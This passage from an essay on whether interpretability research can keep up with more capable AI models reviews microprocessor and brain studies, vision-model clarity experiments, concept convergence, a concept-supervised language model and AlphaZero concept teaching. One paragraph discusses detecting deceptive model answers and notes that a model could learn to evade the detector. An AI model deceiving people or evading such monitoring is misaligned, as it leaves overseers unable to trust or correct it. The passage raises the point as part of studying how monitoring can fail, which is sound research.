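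- A statistical method for inferring which regions influence one another found some true connections, such as from the registers to the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. It missed the influence in the opposite direction.
- A method that reduced all the activity to six patterns found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

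Many engineering students understand this chip, so its complexity cannot explain the failure. Jonas and Kording blame the methods. They suggest their experiments would have worked better if they had controlled exactly which instruction the chip was running, known to look for parts such as adders, or used methods designed to find a hierarchy of parts.

The same problem could affect mechanistic interpretability. If removing a feature stops a model from answering questions about chemistry, the feature might represent a chemical concept or something much more general that chemistry questions also require. Testing many different prompts can help distinguish these possibilities. Interpretability researchers can also isolate one computation more easily than neuroscientists can, for example by giving a model sums to solve, as Ameisen and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, nobody knows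 whether a trained network has a readable description, whereas Jonas and Kording knew that the 6502 had one because people designed it with clearly separated parts.

### Crude electrodes and reward sites

Brains also provide an argument for optimism. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current through certain parts of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed the rat's behaviour. In 1963, Robert Heath reported similar results in people. All three used electrodes much larger than neurons, could not copy a brain or rerun it with a different input, and had no modern statistics or computing.

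Optimists argue that if such crude tools could find the sites of something as important as reward, brains must be easier to read than their size suggests. They say this may be because neurons connect to relatively few others, the energy that long connections use tends to keep related activity close together, and a larger network may have less need to store several concepts in one neuron. Brains did not evolve to be readable, so AI that developers design to be readable might be even easier to read.

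One reply is that brains have to survive injury, so they may have many neighbouring neurons that do similar jobs, which would explain why a wide electrode works. Training puts more pressure on an artificial network to use every neuron efficiently. But developers often add random noise during training, which also favours redundancy, and some models work much the same after researchers remove layers. The famous brain experiments are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember the electrodes that worked.

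A more serious objection is that coarse readings often fail when precision matters. Researchers who find a reward site in an animal's brain cannot tell from it exactly what the animal finds rewarding, or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. A reading can match a human concept well in ordinary cases and still differ from it in the rare cases that matter most for safety.

Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, and a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of the honest answers and 99 percent of the deceptive ones. It would catch 99 of the deceptive answers but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. The flags could be very useful for choosing which answers to investigate. But a flag alone would not show that the model was lying, and a model that had learned to evade the detector might not be flagged at all.

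The electrode experiments therefore support probabilistic understanding. They offer much weaker support for complete understanding, because Olds and Milner could find reward sites without knowing what the individual neurons there computed.

### What researchers can do with a network

Large numbers are easier to deal with in artificial networks than in brains, because researchers can read every parameter exactly and run identical copies of a network. The worm's connectome does not even reliably show which connections are inhibitory. Randi and colleagues had to combine data from 113 worms, and the same stimulation often produced different responses in different worms or at different times. Ablation and patching avoid this problem because they compare runs of the same network.

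Interpretability researchers can also intervene on a network as often as they like without harming it, and recording its activations does not slow it down or change its answers. In worms, the genetic changes that let Randi and colleagues activate and record neurons reduced crawling speed from the normal 0.15 millimetres per second to between 0.02 and 0.03.

Other differences favour the pessimists. People share an evolutionary history with other animals, which gives them some idea of what to look for in animal brains. Rats and people both eat, feel pain and seek rewards, and humans have counterparts to the reward sites found in rats. AI systems have no such shared history with people. Training on human text and images may partly make up for this, and researchers have found some similar features in brains and networks. Still, the lack of a shared history makes the problem of foreignness worse,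 and better access to the parameters does not solve it.

AI models also change faster than brains. The worm's neurons are recognisably the same from one animal to the next, so the 1986 diagram is still useful. But developers regularly replace their models, and work on one may not carry over to the next. The size of AI models is another disadvantage. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times the number of synapses in the fly connectome.

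These differences make a neural network much easier to study than a brain of the same size, but they do not show that researchers can keep up with networks that grow another thousandfold.

### Can a mind understand its equal?

According to an old saying, if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. This is partly true, because no brain could store a complete copy of itself, neuron by neuron, and still have room for anything else.

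But you can understand a system without holding a complete copy of it in your head. A student can explain how the 6502 processor adds two numbers without remembering where all 3,510 transistors are, because the chip has regular parts that a short description can cover. A brain or a network with few regularities would be much harder to describe, but the difficulty depends on how it is organised, not on whether it is as intelligent as the person studying it.

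The saying also applies only to one person without help. To build the fly connectome, software traced the neurons in microscope images, and research groups, paid teams and volunteers corrected the mistakes. One person checking each of the 54.5 million synapses for a minute would need about 450 years of full-time work. A group with computers and written records can therefore understand a system that none of its members could understand alone.

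Dividing the work would not help people understand alien concepts, but the saying gives no reason to think that human brains or AI systems contain any.

Being more intelligent than a system is also neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. People are far more intelligent than *C. elegans* but cannot fully explain it, and they completely understand microprocessors that are far better than they are at arithmetic. Neither case shows what would happen with a machine that was better than people at nearly everything.

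Schwartz's cat has no instruments, writing or colleagues, so it is a poor model for a field of researchers. But Schwartz also gives a more concrete example from particle physics, where neural networks identify top quarks, a type of unstable particle, significantly better than traditional methods based on physicists' knowledge. Researchers can extract a few understandable measurements from such a network, but Schwartz says the network always does better than those measurements alone and expects the gap to grow. The example shows that a simple explanation can miss part of what makes a network successful, but not that people could never understand the rest.

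## Whether stronger models have clearer or stranger concepts

Premise 3 of the argument against scaling is that a growing share of a model's concepts has no human counterpart. On Olah's curve, this happens only above human-level performance. Below that level, concepts should get clearer as models improve.

In the comments on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the dip in the curve, Olah wrote that he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition that might not be true, so evidence about it has to come from comparing actual models.

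### Clearer features in better vision models

Olah did think there was some real trend behind the curve. A network that classifies handwritten digits with no layer between input and output is easy to understand, but adding a single layer makes it very hard. Larger image networks are perhaps slightly easier, and the trend continues through AlexNet to InceptionV1. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic.

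Olah's original idea was that weak models lack the capacity for the right concepts, but he also listed other possible causes. Weak models may instead overfit, meaning they memorise details of their training examples. They may have more superposition, or the pattern may be peculiar to vision models. He suspected a mix of causes.

What we should expect from stronger models depends on the cause. If weak models lack the capacity for good concepts, more capacity should help. If they overfit, more varied data should help, even in a network of the same size. If the cause is superposition, the concepts in weak models may already be clear, even though their neurons are confusing.

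In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of varied data. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges enemies and saws to reach a coin. They found features in the network for coins, saws, enemies and the edges of platforms.

To check that the network used these features, they edited its weights to blind it to saws. It then failed 12.76 percent of levels by hitting a saw, up from 0.37 percent, and its other failures hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible to the original network, it failed 32 percent of levels this way. The network must therefore have had ways of detecting saws besides the feature they found.

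They then limited the number of levels available in training. For each number they trained two networks, and two researchers judged how many of eight features in each network made sense. The table gives averages over both networks and both researchers.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
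| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The networks that performed best on new levels also had the clearest features. The network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

The ratings were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that varied training data produces interpretable features "highly unproven".

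The clear features were also mostly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised colour patterns, and later ones combined objects in ways that were hard to decipher. CoinRun randomises where objects are but uses only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, so the features were clear at the level where the data varied. A more capable model could therefore have clear concepts for some things and muddled ones for others.

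### A human test of nine vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured clarity with a much larger experiment. They compared nine image classifiers and chose more than 80 units at random from each, 767 in all. A unit was usually a channel, which is one neuron's weights applied at every position in the image.

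Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least. They then had to pick which of two more photographs activated the unit more strongly. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should usually get this right, while someone guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

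When the example images were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. The oldest model, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the latest designs were harder. Training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't help overall, though it may have made later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear. Models whose decisions were more like people's did not have clearer units either.

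Zimmermann and colleagues also tried synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. These helped people less than photographs did, and seemed to help even less in more accurate models.

The 80 percent figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because they were choosing between the most and least activating photographs in the collection. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. People had understood the units' strongest responses but not their ordinary ones. Critics likewise said that the name of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature fit only its strongest responses.

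The study starts with InceptionV1, so it doesn't contradict Olah's observation about AlexNet. But it shows that the improvement he saw did not continue as parameters increased thirteenfold and accuracy rose substantially.

Its main limitation is that it tested single units. If newer models rely more on superposition, their units could become more confusing while the directions that represent their concepts become clearer. Repeating the experiment with SAE features would help settle this, and a random sample of features would be enough to compare models. Testing every feature would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that price per unit, testing the 12 million live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $43 million.

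### Small language models are already clear

The left side of the curve looks different for language models. In an exchange reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said he was not convinced that the valley exists in language models. Single-layer transformers are fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones, whereas tiny image networks are very hard to interpret.

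The post's author replied that this could still fit the curve. One-layer transformers might be on the easy slope at the far left, and current large models might still be in the valley. Stronger models would then develop crisper concepts, such as a single concept for both "cheese" and "fromage". This is possible, but it makes the curve very hard to test, because if a larger model is harder to interpret, nobody can tell whether it is entering the valley or has passed the peak.

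One commenter guessed that the difference comes from the input. Text arrives as separate symbols, which suit clean, logical procedures, while an image network has to use many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Olah thought that superposition was the main cause of difficulty in language models, because their features are usually much sparser than those of vision models. If he is right, large language models may be hard to read because their many features overlap. Better ways of separating them would then help, and the difficulty would not imply that the concepts are foreign to humans.

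The curve also plots strength as a single quantity. The post's author pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already better than people in some respects. A model can be much better than people at recalling facts and much worse at planning, so its concepts could be on different parts of the curve for different tasks.

Another commenter suggested plotting the total amount of capability that people can interpret, rather than the share. A tiny transformer may be almost completely understandable but do very little. People might understand a smaller share of a stronger model's capability but more of it in total. Premise 3 concerns the share, so it could be true even if researchers understand more about each new model than they did about the last.

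### Vision models beyond human accuracy

The best evidence for the falling part of the curve comes from image classifiers that match or exceed human accuracy. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared such classifiers with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects. For each classifier, they fitted weighted sums of a layer's activations to the neurons' responses to the same images, then tested how well these sums predicted other recordings.

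For years, more accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better. This trend ended at about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in the responses. Networks more accurate than that predicted the responses less well. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had earlier reported a similar decline across 104 networks.

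Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal with a second set of recordings and hundreds of networks, of which 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. They also examined the number of parameters, the number of layers, the type of architecture and the training data, but none of these explained which of the more accurate networks matched the neurons better.

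They also compared networks with people directly. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts of a picture that they thought mattered for recognising the object. The researchers calculated which pixels most influenced each network's decision. The best match, a network trained on images altered to fool it, captured about half of the variation in what people highlighted. As networks became more accurate, they matched people less, because they relied on things such as background textures and even labels or watermarks.

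These networks use different evidence from people, but the concepts involved may still be familiar. For example, people don't use watermarks to recognise fish, but they can immediately understand that a network does. Linsley and colleagues describe the networks' strategies as "entirely novel—and often inscrutable", but they measured how closely networks resemble people or monkeys, not whether people could understand the strategies. Their results show that stronger vision models become less human-like, which makes foreign concepts more plausible but doesn't show that the share of such concepts has grown.

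Earlier studies that Linsley and colleagues describe found that more accurate networks made decisions, and even mistakes, more like people's. Someone who looked only at the outputs might conclude that the networks were becoming more human, even though the evidence they relied on was becoming less like what people use.

The decline may not be inevitable as networks become more capable. Linsley and colleagues used harmonization, a training method that rewards a network for relying on the parts of a picture that people consider important. Harmonized networks used evidence more like the evidence people use, and they predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better. Developers can therefore train a network to use more human strategies, but they have to do so deliberately.

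An equivalent test for language models could ask people and models of different strengths a question about a passage, then compare which words they rely on to answer it.

### Whether different models converge on the same concepts

There is also a theoretical reason to expect stronger models to keep familiar concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that training data reflects regularities in the world, and that a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it learns those regularities. People have to learn them too, so if some concepts fit the world better than others, very different capable minds might arrive at the same ones.

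According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained separately on similar tasks develop the same features and circuits, as Olah found in vision networks. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if one learned from images and another from text. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, almost any intelligent system, including a person, would find some of the same summaries of the world useful. For example, someone can predict the pressure of a gas from its amount, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules, so a very different mind would probably also find temperature a useful concept.

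To test for convergence, researchers need to compare networks whose neurons do not correspond to one another. One method looks at which inputs each network treats as similar. For each of *n* inputs, researchers find the *k* other inputs whose activation vectors are closest to it in network *A*, and then do the same in network *B*. The similarity of the networks is the average share of these neighbours that they have in common:

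$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

*N*<sub>*A*</sub>(*i*) is the set of neighbours of input *i* in network *A*. If a photograph of a sparrow has ten nearest neighbours in each network and six are the same, the photograph scores 0.6. With 1,000 photographs, two unrelated networks would share about 1 percent of their neighbours by chance. A score of 0.1 would therefore be ten times the chance level, but the networks would still disagree about nine neighbours in ten.

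Two networks can get a high score even if they use different concepts. Both might place huskies close to wolves, one because of the animals' shape and the other because of the snow in the background. The score compares how the two networks arrange their inputs, and many different sets of concepts can produce a similar arrangement.

It's also hard to compare individual features across models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) cites recent evidence that SAEs trained on the same network from different random starting values find different sets of features. If so, differences between the SAEs of two networks are weak evidence that the networks themselves have different features. The paper also cites research showing that models with identical performance can work in very different ways internally, which counts against a strong form of universality.

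Compared with the monkey recordings, networks seemed to grow more like brains for several years, but then the trend reversed. Evidence suggests that today's models are becoming more alike, but that trend could also reverse in stronger models.

Only the natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would count directly against premise 3. Convergence among models would not be enough, because they could all converge on concepts that people do not share. Work on one model would then carry over to the next, but the concepts would be just as unfamiliar to us.

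Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn for handling new cases, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. Regularities in the world make short descriptions possible, but people may not be able to use those descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is not generally easier to understand than the original file.

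### Models that learn without human examples

Most of the models in these comparisons learned from things people made. ImageNet sorts photographs into categories that people chose, and people also decided what to photograph. Text reflects human concepts even more thoroughly. Two language models could therefore share a concept of justice because both learned it from human writing, even if intelligent systems don't tend to discover it independently.

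We can infer little from agreement between such models about a program that learns Go by playing against itself, or a model that learns from measurements of molecules. The Go program has the rules and the results of its games but no human commentary. If it developed the same strategic concepts as human players, that would be much better evidence for natural abstractions than agreement between two chatbots.

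The CoinRun network is somewhere in between. It learned without human examples, by trial and error with a reward for reaching the coin, and still developed features that people recognise. Those features were for the coins, saws and enemies that the game's designers had created, while features for combinations of objects were hard to decipher. Nobody designed the strategic patterns of Go or the ways a protein can fold, so models of them may have fewer concepts that people already know.

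*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a forum essay, argues more generally that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the subject it has to learn. Human writing covers everything that people can discuss, so the essay predicts that any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret at first, however its developers built it. On this view, the share of foreign concepts would depend less on a model's strength than on how well people understand its subject. A very capable model of tax law might have mostly familiar concepts, while a weaker model of protein chemistry might have many that nobody has named.

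### Training a model to use human concepts

Developers could also train models to be interpretable from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced weight-sparse transformers, language models in which training forces most of the weights to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes circuits easier to find. But a neuron with only three inputs can still represent a distinction that nobody has named.

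Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs tried to supply the concepts themselves. They used an automated process to tag millions of documents, then merged the tags into a list of more than 33,000 concepts. The list includes broad topics such as sports, narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and tones such as sarcasm. A separate model then labelled about 11 billion chunks of training text with the concepts in each.

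In a check of the list, people saw the words most characteristic of 100 of the concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and were incoherent in 17 percent. In a blind comparison of labels for 34 concepts, people rated the automatic labels slightly higher than labels written by other people, at 3.98 against 3.50 out of 5.

The language model has a concept module just before its final step. An ordinary transformer turns its last activation vector, *h*, directly into a score for each possible token. The module first rewrites that vector as a sum of three parts:

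$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of directions for the 33,000 labelled concepts. The unknown part, *û*, is a weighted sum of directions for about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the score for each token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. Training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, for representing the rest of the vector in the unknown part, and for keeping the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information.

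The researchers trained small models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power, then trained Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. With more computing power, the small models detected labelled concepts more accurately and separated the known part from the unknown part more cleanly. More of each prediction came from the module instead of the residual. The labelled concepts' directions also promoted words that fitted their labels better, as rated by a language model.

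The trend was less steady within the long training run that produced Steerling-8B. The overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply in the last third of the first stage of training. The match between labels and words peaked in the first third, at nearly 4 out of 5, and then declined. The researchers blamed the overlap on two of their training schedules and reduced it in a later stage.

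Madsen and colleagues conclude that, by these measures, models become easier to understand as they scale. However, the measures cover only a fixed list of 33,000 labelled concepts, so they cannot show whether the share of foreign concepts rises or falls. A stronger model could use every concept on the list more cleanly and also develop a million that are not on it.

The share of a prediction that comes from the module, about 88 percent for Steerling-8B, has a similar problem because it counts known (labelled) and unknown concepts together. Suppose the known concepts contribute 6 points to a token's score, the unknown concepts 2 and the residual 2. The module's share is 80 percent. It would still be 80 percent if the known concepts contributed 2 points and the unknown concepts 6, even though the known concepts would then account for a fifth of the score instead of three fifths.

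The loss in capability is hard to separate from other differences between the models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six other models of similar size averaged about 58. It did better than Llama 2 7B (48.2) and much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3). The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and had different training data. The small models allow a fairer comparison. The researchers report that the module caused a small, fixed shift in how those models' performance improved with scale, not a growing penalty. But the module made up about 89 percent of all parameters in the smallest models, which distorted the trend. All of these tests come from the company that built Steerling-8B.

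The researchers tried removing the residual in a smaller model, which forced every prediction through the known and unknown concepts, but decided against it because it reduced capability too much. Even with about 130,000 concepts available, the model did better with an additional channel that nobody had interpreted, so supervision on human concepts did not keep everything else out. The unknown concepts and the residual may contain mostly familiar things that the list left out, such as individual London boroughs, or they may contain concepts foreign to humans.

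A concept's label can also be correct but incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Someone reading the label would miss part of what the model was using.

The module also explains only the last step. In Steerling-8B it makes up about 4 percent of the parameters, and the rest of the network computes how active each concept should be. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the entire model. The model could use a foreign concept only in earlier layers, and that concept would then appear in the module only as a change in the strength of familiar concepts.

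## Concepts humans lack, and whether they can learn them

Foreign concepts can permanently block interpretability only if people cannot learn them. Premise 4 of the argument against scaling is that neither learning nor tools improve human understanding enough to keep up with models. The claim about learning raises the philosophical question of whether some concepts are beyond human minds altogether, and the practical question of whether experts can learn a concept that only a machine has used. Researchers have begun to test the practical question, mainly with chess.

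### Machine-only and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use much the same sets as Pierucci and colleagues, with *C*<sub>*M*</sub> for the machine's concepts and *C*<sub>*H*</sub> for those of the person interpreting it, and add a third:

$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

The set on the right contains the machine-only concepts, and *C*<sub>*A*</sub> contains the alien ones, which people could not grasp even with effort, translation and good explanations.

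The high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 was a machine-only concept until Olah and colleagues worked out what it responded to. Since they could learn it, it was never alien. Showing that a concept is alien is much harder, because someone who fails to learn it can't tell whether it is beyond them or was badly explained.

Writers also use the word "alien" differently. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes some chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms.

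Ayonrinde and Jaburi think alien concepts are a problem for interpretability if a model has many of them or if they are vital to its behaviour. A few would not necessarily matter. For example, researchers could ignore an alien concept that a model used only to choose between two equally good synonyms.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, this trouble will not arise. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people as much time as they need, concise explanations, and aids such as external memory.

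Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They ask other researchers to state it precisely and then prove or refute it.

The principle is not yet precise enough to test. An explanatory complexity class would be a group of minds that can all understand one another, but nobody has defined one. If people could not understand a model, a defender of the principle could always say the model belonged to a higher class. "Most" is also undefined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that it could refer to the share of variance explained, but Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small part of the variance can matter far more to a model's answers than the rest.

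The principle does not require people and machines to start with the same concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of universality:

- **Universality of learned concepts.** At sufficient scale, all neural systems develop the same concepts.
- **Universality of learnable concepts.** People can understand a machine's concepts if they get the right explanation, even if they would never have developed those concepts themselves.

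If people already share a machine's concepts, they have nothing to learn, so universality of learned concepts implies universality of learnable concepts. But people could still be able to learn a machine's concepts even if they don't already share them. Linsley and colleagues' finding that stronger vision models become less like monkeys' brains therefore counts against universality of learned concepts, but not of learnable ones.

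An explanation also has to be short enough to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect its length to grow more slowly than the number of parameters and not to depend on the number of possible inputs. Growth this slow can still produce very long explanations. For a model with a trillion parameters, an explanation whose length grew with the square root of that number might take a million words, about as many as ten books, and one whose length grew with the 0.9th power might take 63 billion words.

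Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a proof of the principle would probably show only that good explanations exist, and that finding them might take a great deal of computation. Interpretability could therefore fail in practice even if the principle is true.

### Thoughts that people cannot think

Hamming suggested that some thoughts may be unthinkable, and Victor replied that instruments can help. In Victor's example, someone looks at ultrasound on a screen. That person already has the concepts of pitch and loudness, so the instrument supplies only the missing sensation. For an unthinkable thought, the instrument would have to supply the concept. Mathematical notation may be the nearest example of such an instrument. Nobody can picture a space with 4,096 dimensions, but people can calculate distances and angles in one and use the results to find features. People disagree about whether this amounts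 to grasping the space or only learning to work with it.

The philosopher Colin McGinn sides with Hamming. McGinn argues that any kind of mind can form only some concepts. A monkey can't form the concept of an electron, and there may be questions that people are equally unable to answer. McGinn calls this cognitive closure. He thinks one such question is how the brain produces consciousness, though a different kind of mind might find it easy to answer.

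The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can grasp any explanation that any mind can. The argument starts from the fact that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that another computer can. If people are universal in a similar way, a more capable machine is ahead of them only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with writing and computers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe their principle as closely analogous to Deutsch's view.

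The comparison with computers does not show that people can understand every computation they can carry out. With enough time and paper, anyone could work out a network's output by hand, one multiplication at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of these steps the straightforward explanation. It exists for every network and formally proves that a given input leads to a given output, but it is far too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation.

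The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could recognise a completely untranslatable set of concepts. People have to make sense of a good part of a creature's behaviour to treat it as language, so if they could translate none of it, they would have no reason to think it was language.

Interpretability researchers are in a somewhat better position, because ablation can show that a pattern of activity affects the output before anyone knows what the pattern means. Davidson's argument also applies less clearly to partial failures of translation. If a model shared most of its concepts with people, people could notice the few they couldn't translate.

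Each view implies a different interpretation of the same evidence. Suppose ablation shows that a feature is important, but experts still can't apply the concept to new cases after years of studying examples, diagrams and explanations. McGinn could count this as a sign of cognitive closure. Deutsch could reply that the experts needed more time or a better explanation, and Davidson could ask what reason the experts had to call the feature a concept.

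A success would be harder to dispute. If experts learn a concept that only a machine had, that concept was not alien, and Victor was right about at least one case. But no number of successes would prove Deutsch's claim that humans can understand every explanation, or rule out McGinn's claim that some are beyond us.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for such a success because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, plays far better than any person and learned by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, although AlphaZero may not use all of these concepts.

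In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses this output to explore continuations and choose a move. The researchers sought new ideas and new ways to use familiar ones, and treated both as superhuman knowledge. They were not trying to teach sheer calculation, which may account for part of AlphaZero's advantage.

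They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, separated by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. For each one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones from its search, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated them:

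$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> is the activity of one layer after *t* steps of the chosen continuation, *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> is the activity after *t* steps of a worse one, and *T* is the number of steps compared. The direction *v* represents the concept. Its dot product with the activity measures how strongly the concept is present, and this score must be at least as high for the chosen continuation as for the worse one at every step. If AlphaZero chose a continuation to avoid something, the inequality reverses. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* favours a direction that uses few neurons. Setting *v* to zero would also satisfy the inequality, so a practical version needs some minimum difference between the two sides.

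To check the method, the researchers applied a version of it to human concepts that already had labels. In one late layer, the directions it found ordered new cases correctly 99 percent of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92 percent for strategic themes, and 76 percent for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program. Strengthening a strategic theme's direction also helped the network solve puzzles on that theme, so these directions could affect its moves.

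Many of the directions found in AlphaZero's own play represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

**Teachability.** The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this student improved more on it than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

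To test whether each concept was novel, the researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games, then tried to reconstruct the concept's direction from patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

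About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Because the researchers selected the concepts that looked easiest to teach, the experiment could not measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien. The figure is also not the share of concepts that people could learn, since the filters removed familiar ones too, and a concept that is hard to teach to a network might be easy to teach to a person.

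The novelty filter is also only an indirect test of whether any player has thought of a concept, because it measures how well AlphaZero's representation of human games captures that concept. A grandmaster could know an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. They chose players at this level partly because the concepts might be just within their reach.

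Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
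|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

In total, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle.

One concept involved improving the position of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king and then moved the bishop to another square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that square. Players already know how to provoke weaknesses like this, but the idea that the weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage may have been new. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called its move "clever".

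Another grandmaster did not seem to learn a concept about gaining space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed some of the plan behind it. They rejected its move in a later puzzle because the opponent could then try to hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero kept advancing its own pawn instead of trying to win the material back. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be hard to learn or may require more examples.

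The concepts were partly familiar. When the researchers compared them with labelled human concepts, the first had strong links to "space" and "recapture", and the second to active rooks and an unsafe king. They concluded that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that break human rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early. The result therefore shows more about learning new combinations of known concepts than about learning a concept with no familiar parts.

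The study has other weaknesses besides its small number of players and puzzles. The later puzzles may have been easier than the earlier ones, since puzzles on the same concept can vary in difficulty. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers had made this comparison for the student network.

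The scores may also understate how much the grandmasters learned. In the last test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another. They may have understood the idea but trusted their habits more.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. The evidence supports that modest claim reasonably well. It also counts against any version of premise 4 in which people cannot learn from a machine that outperforms them. It does not show how far such learning can go, or whether it would work in subjects where answers are harder to check than in chess.

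### New words for machine concepts

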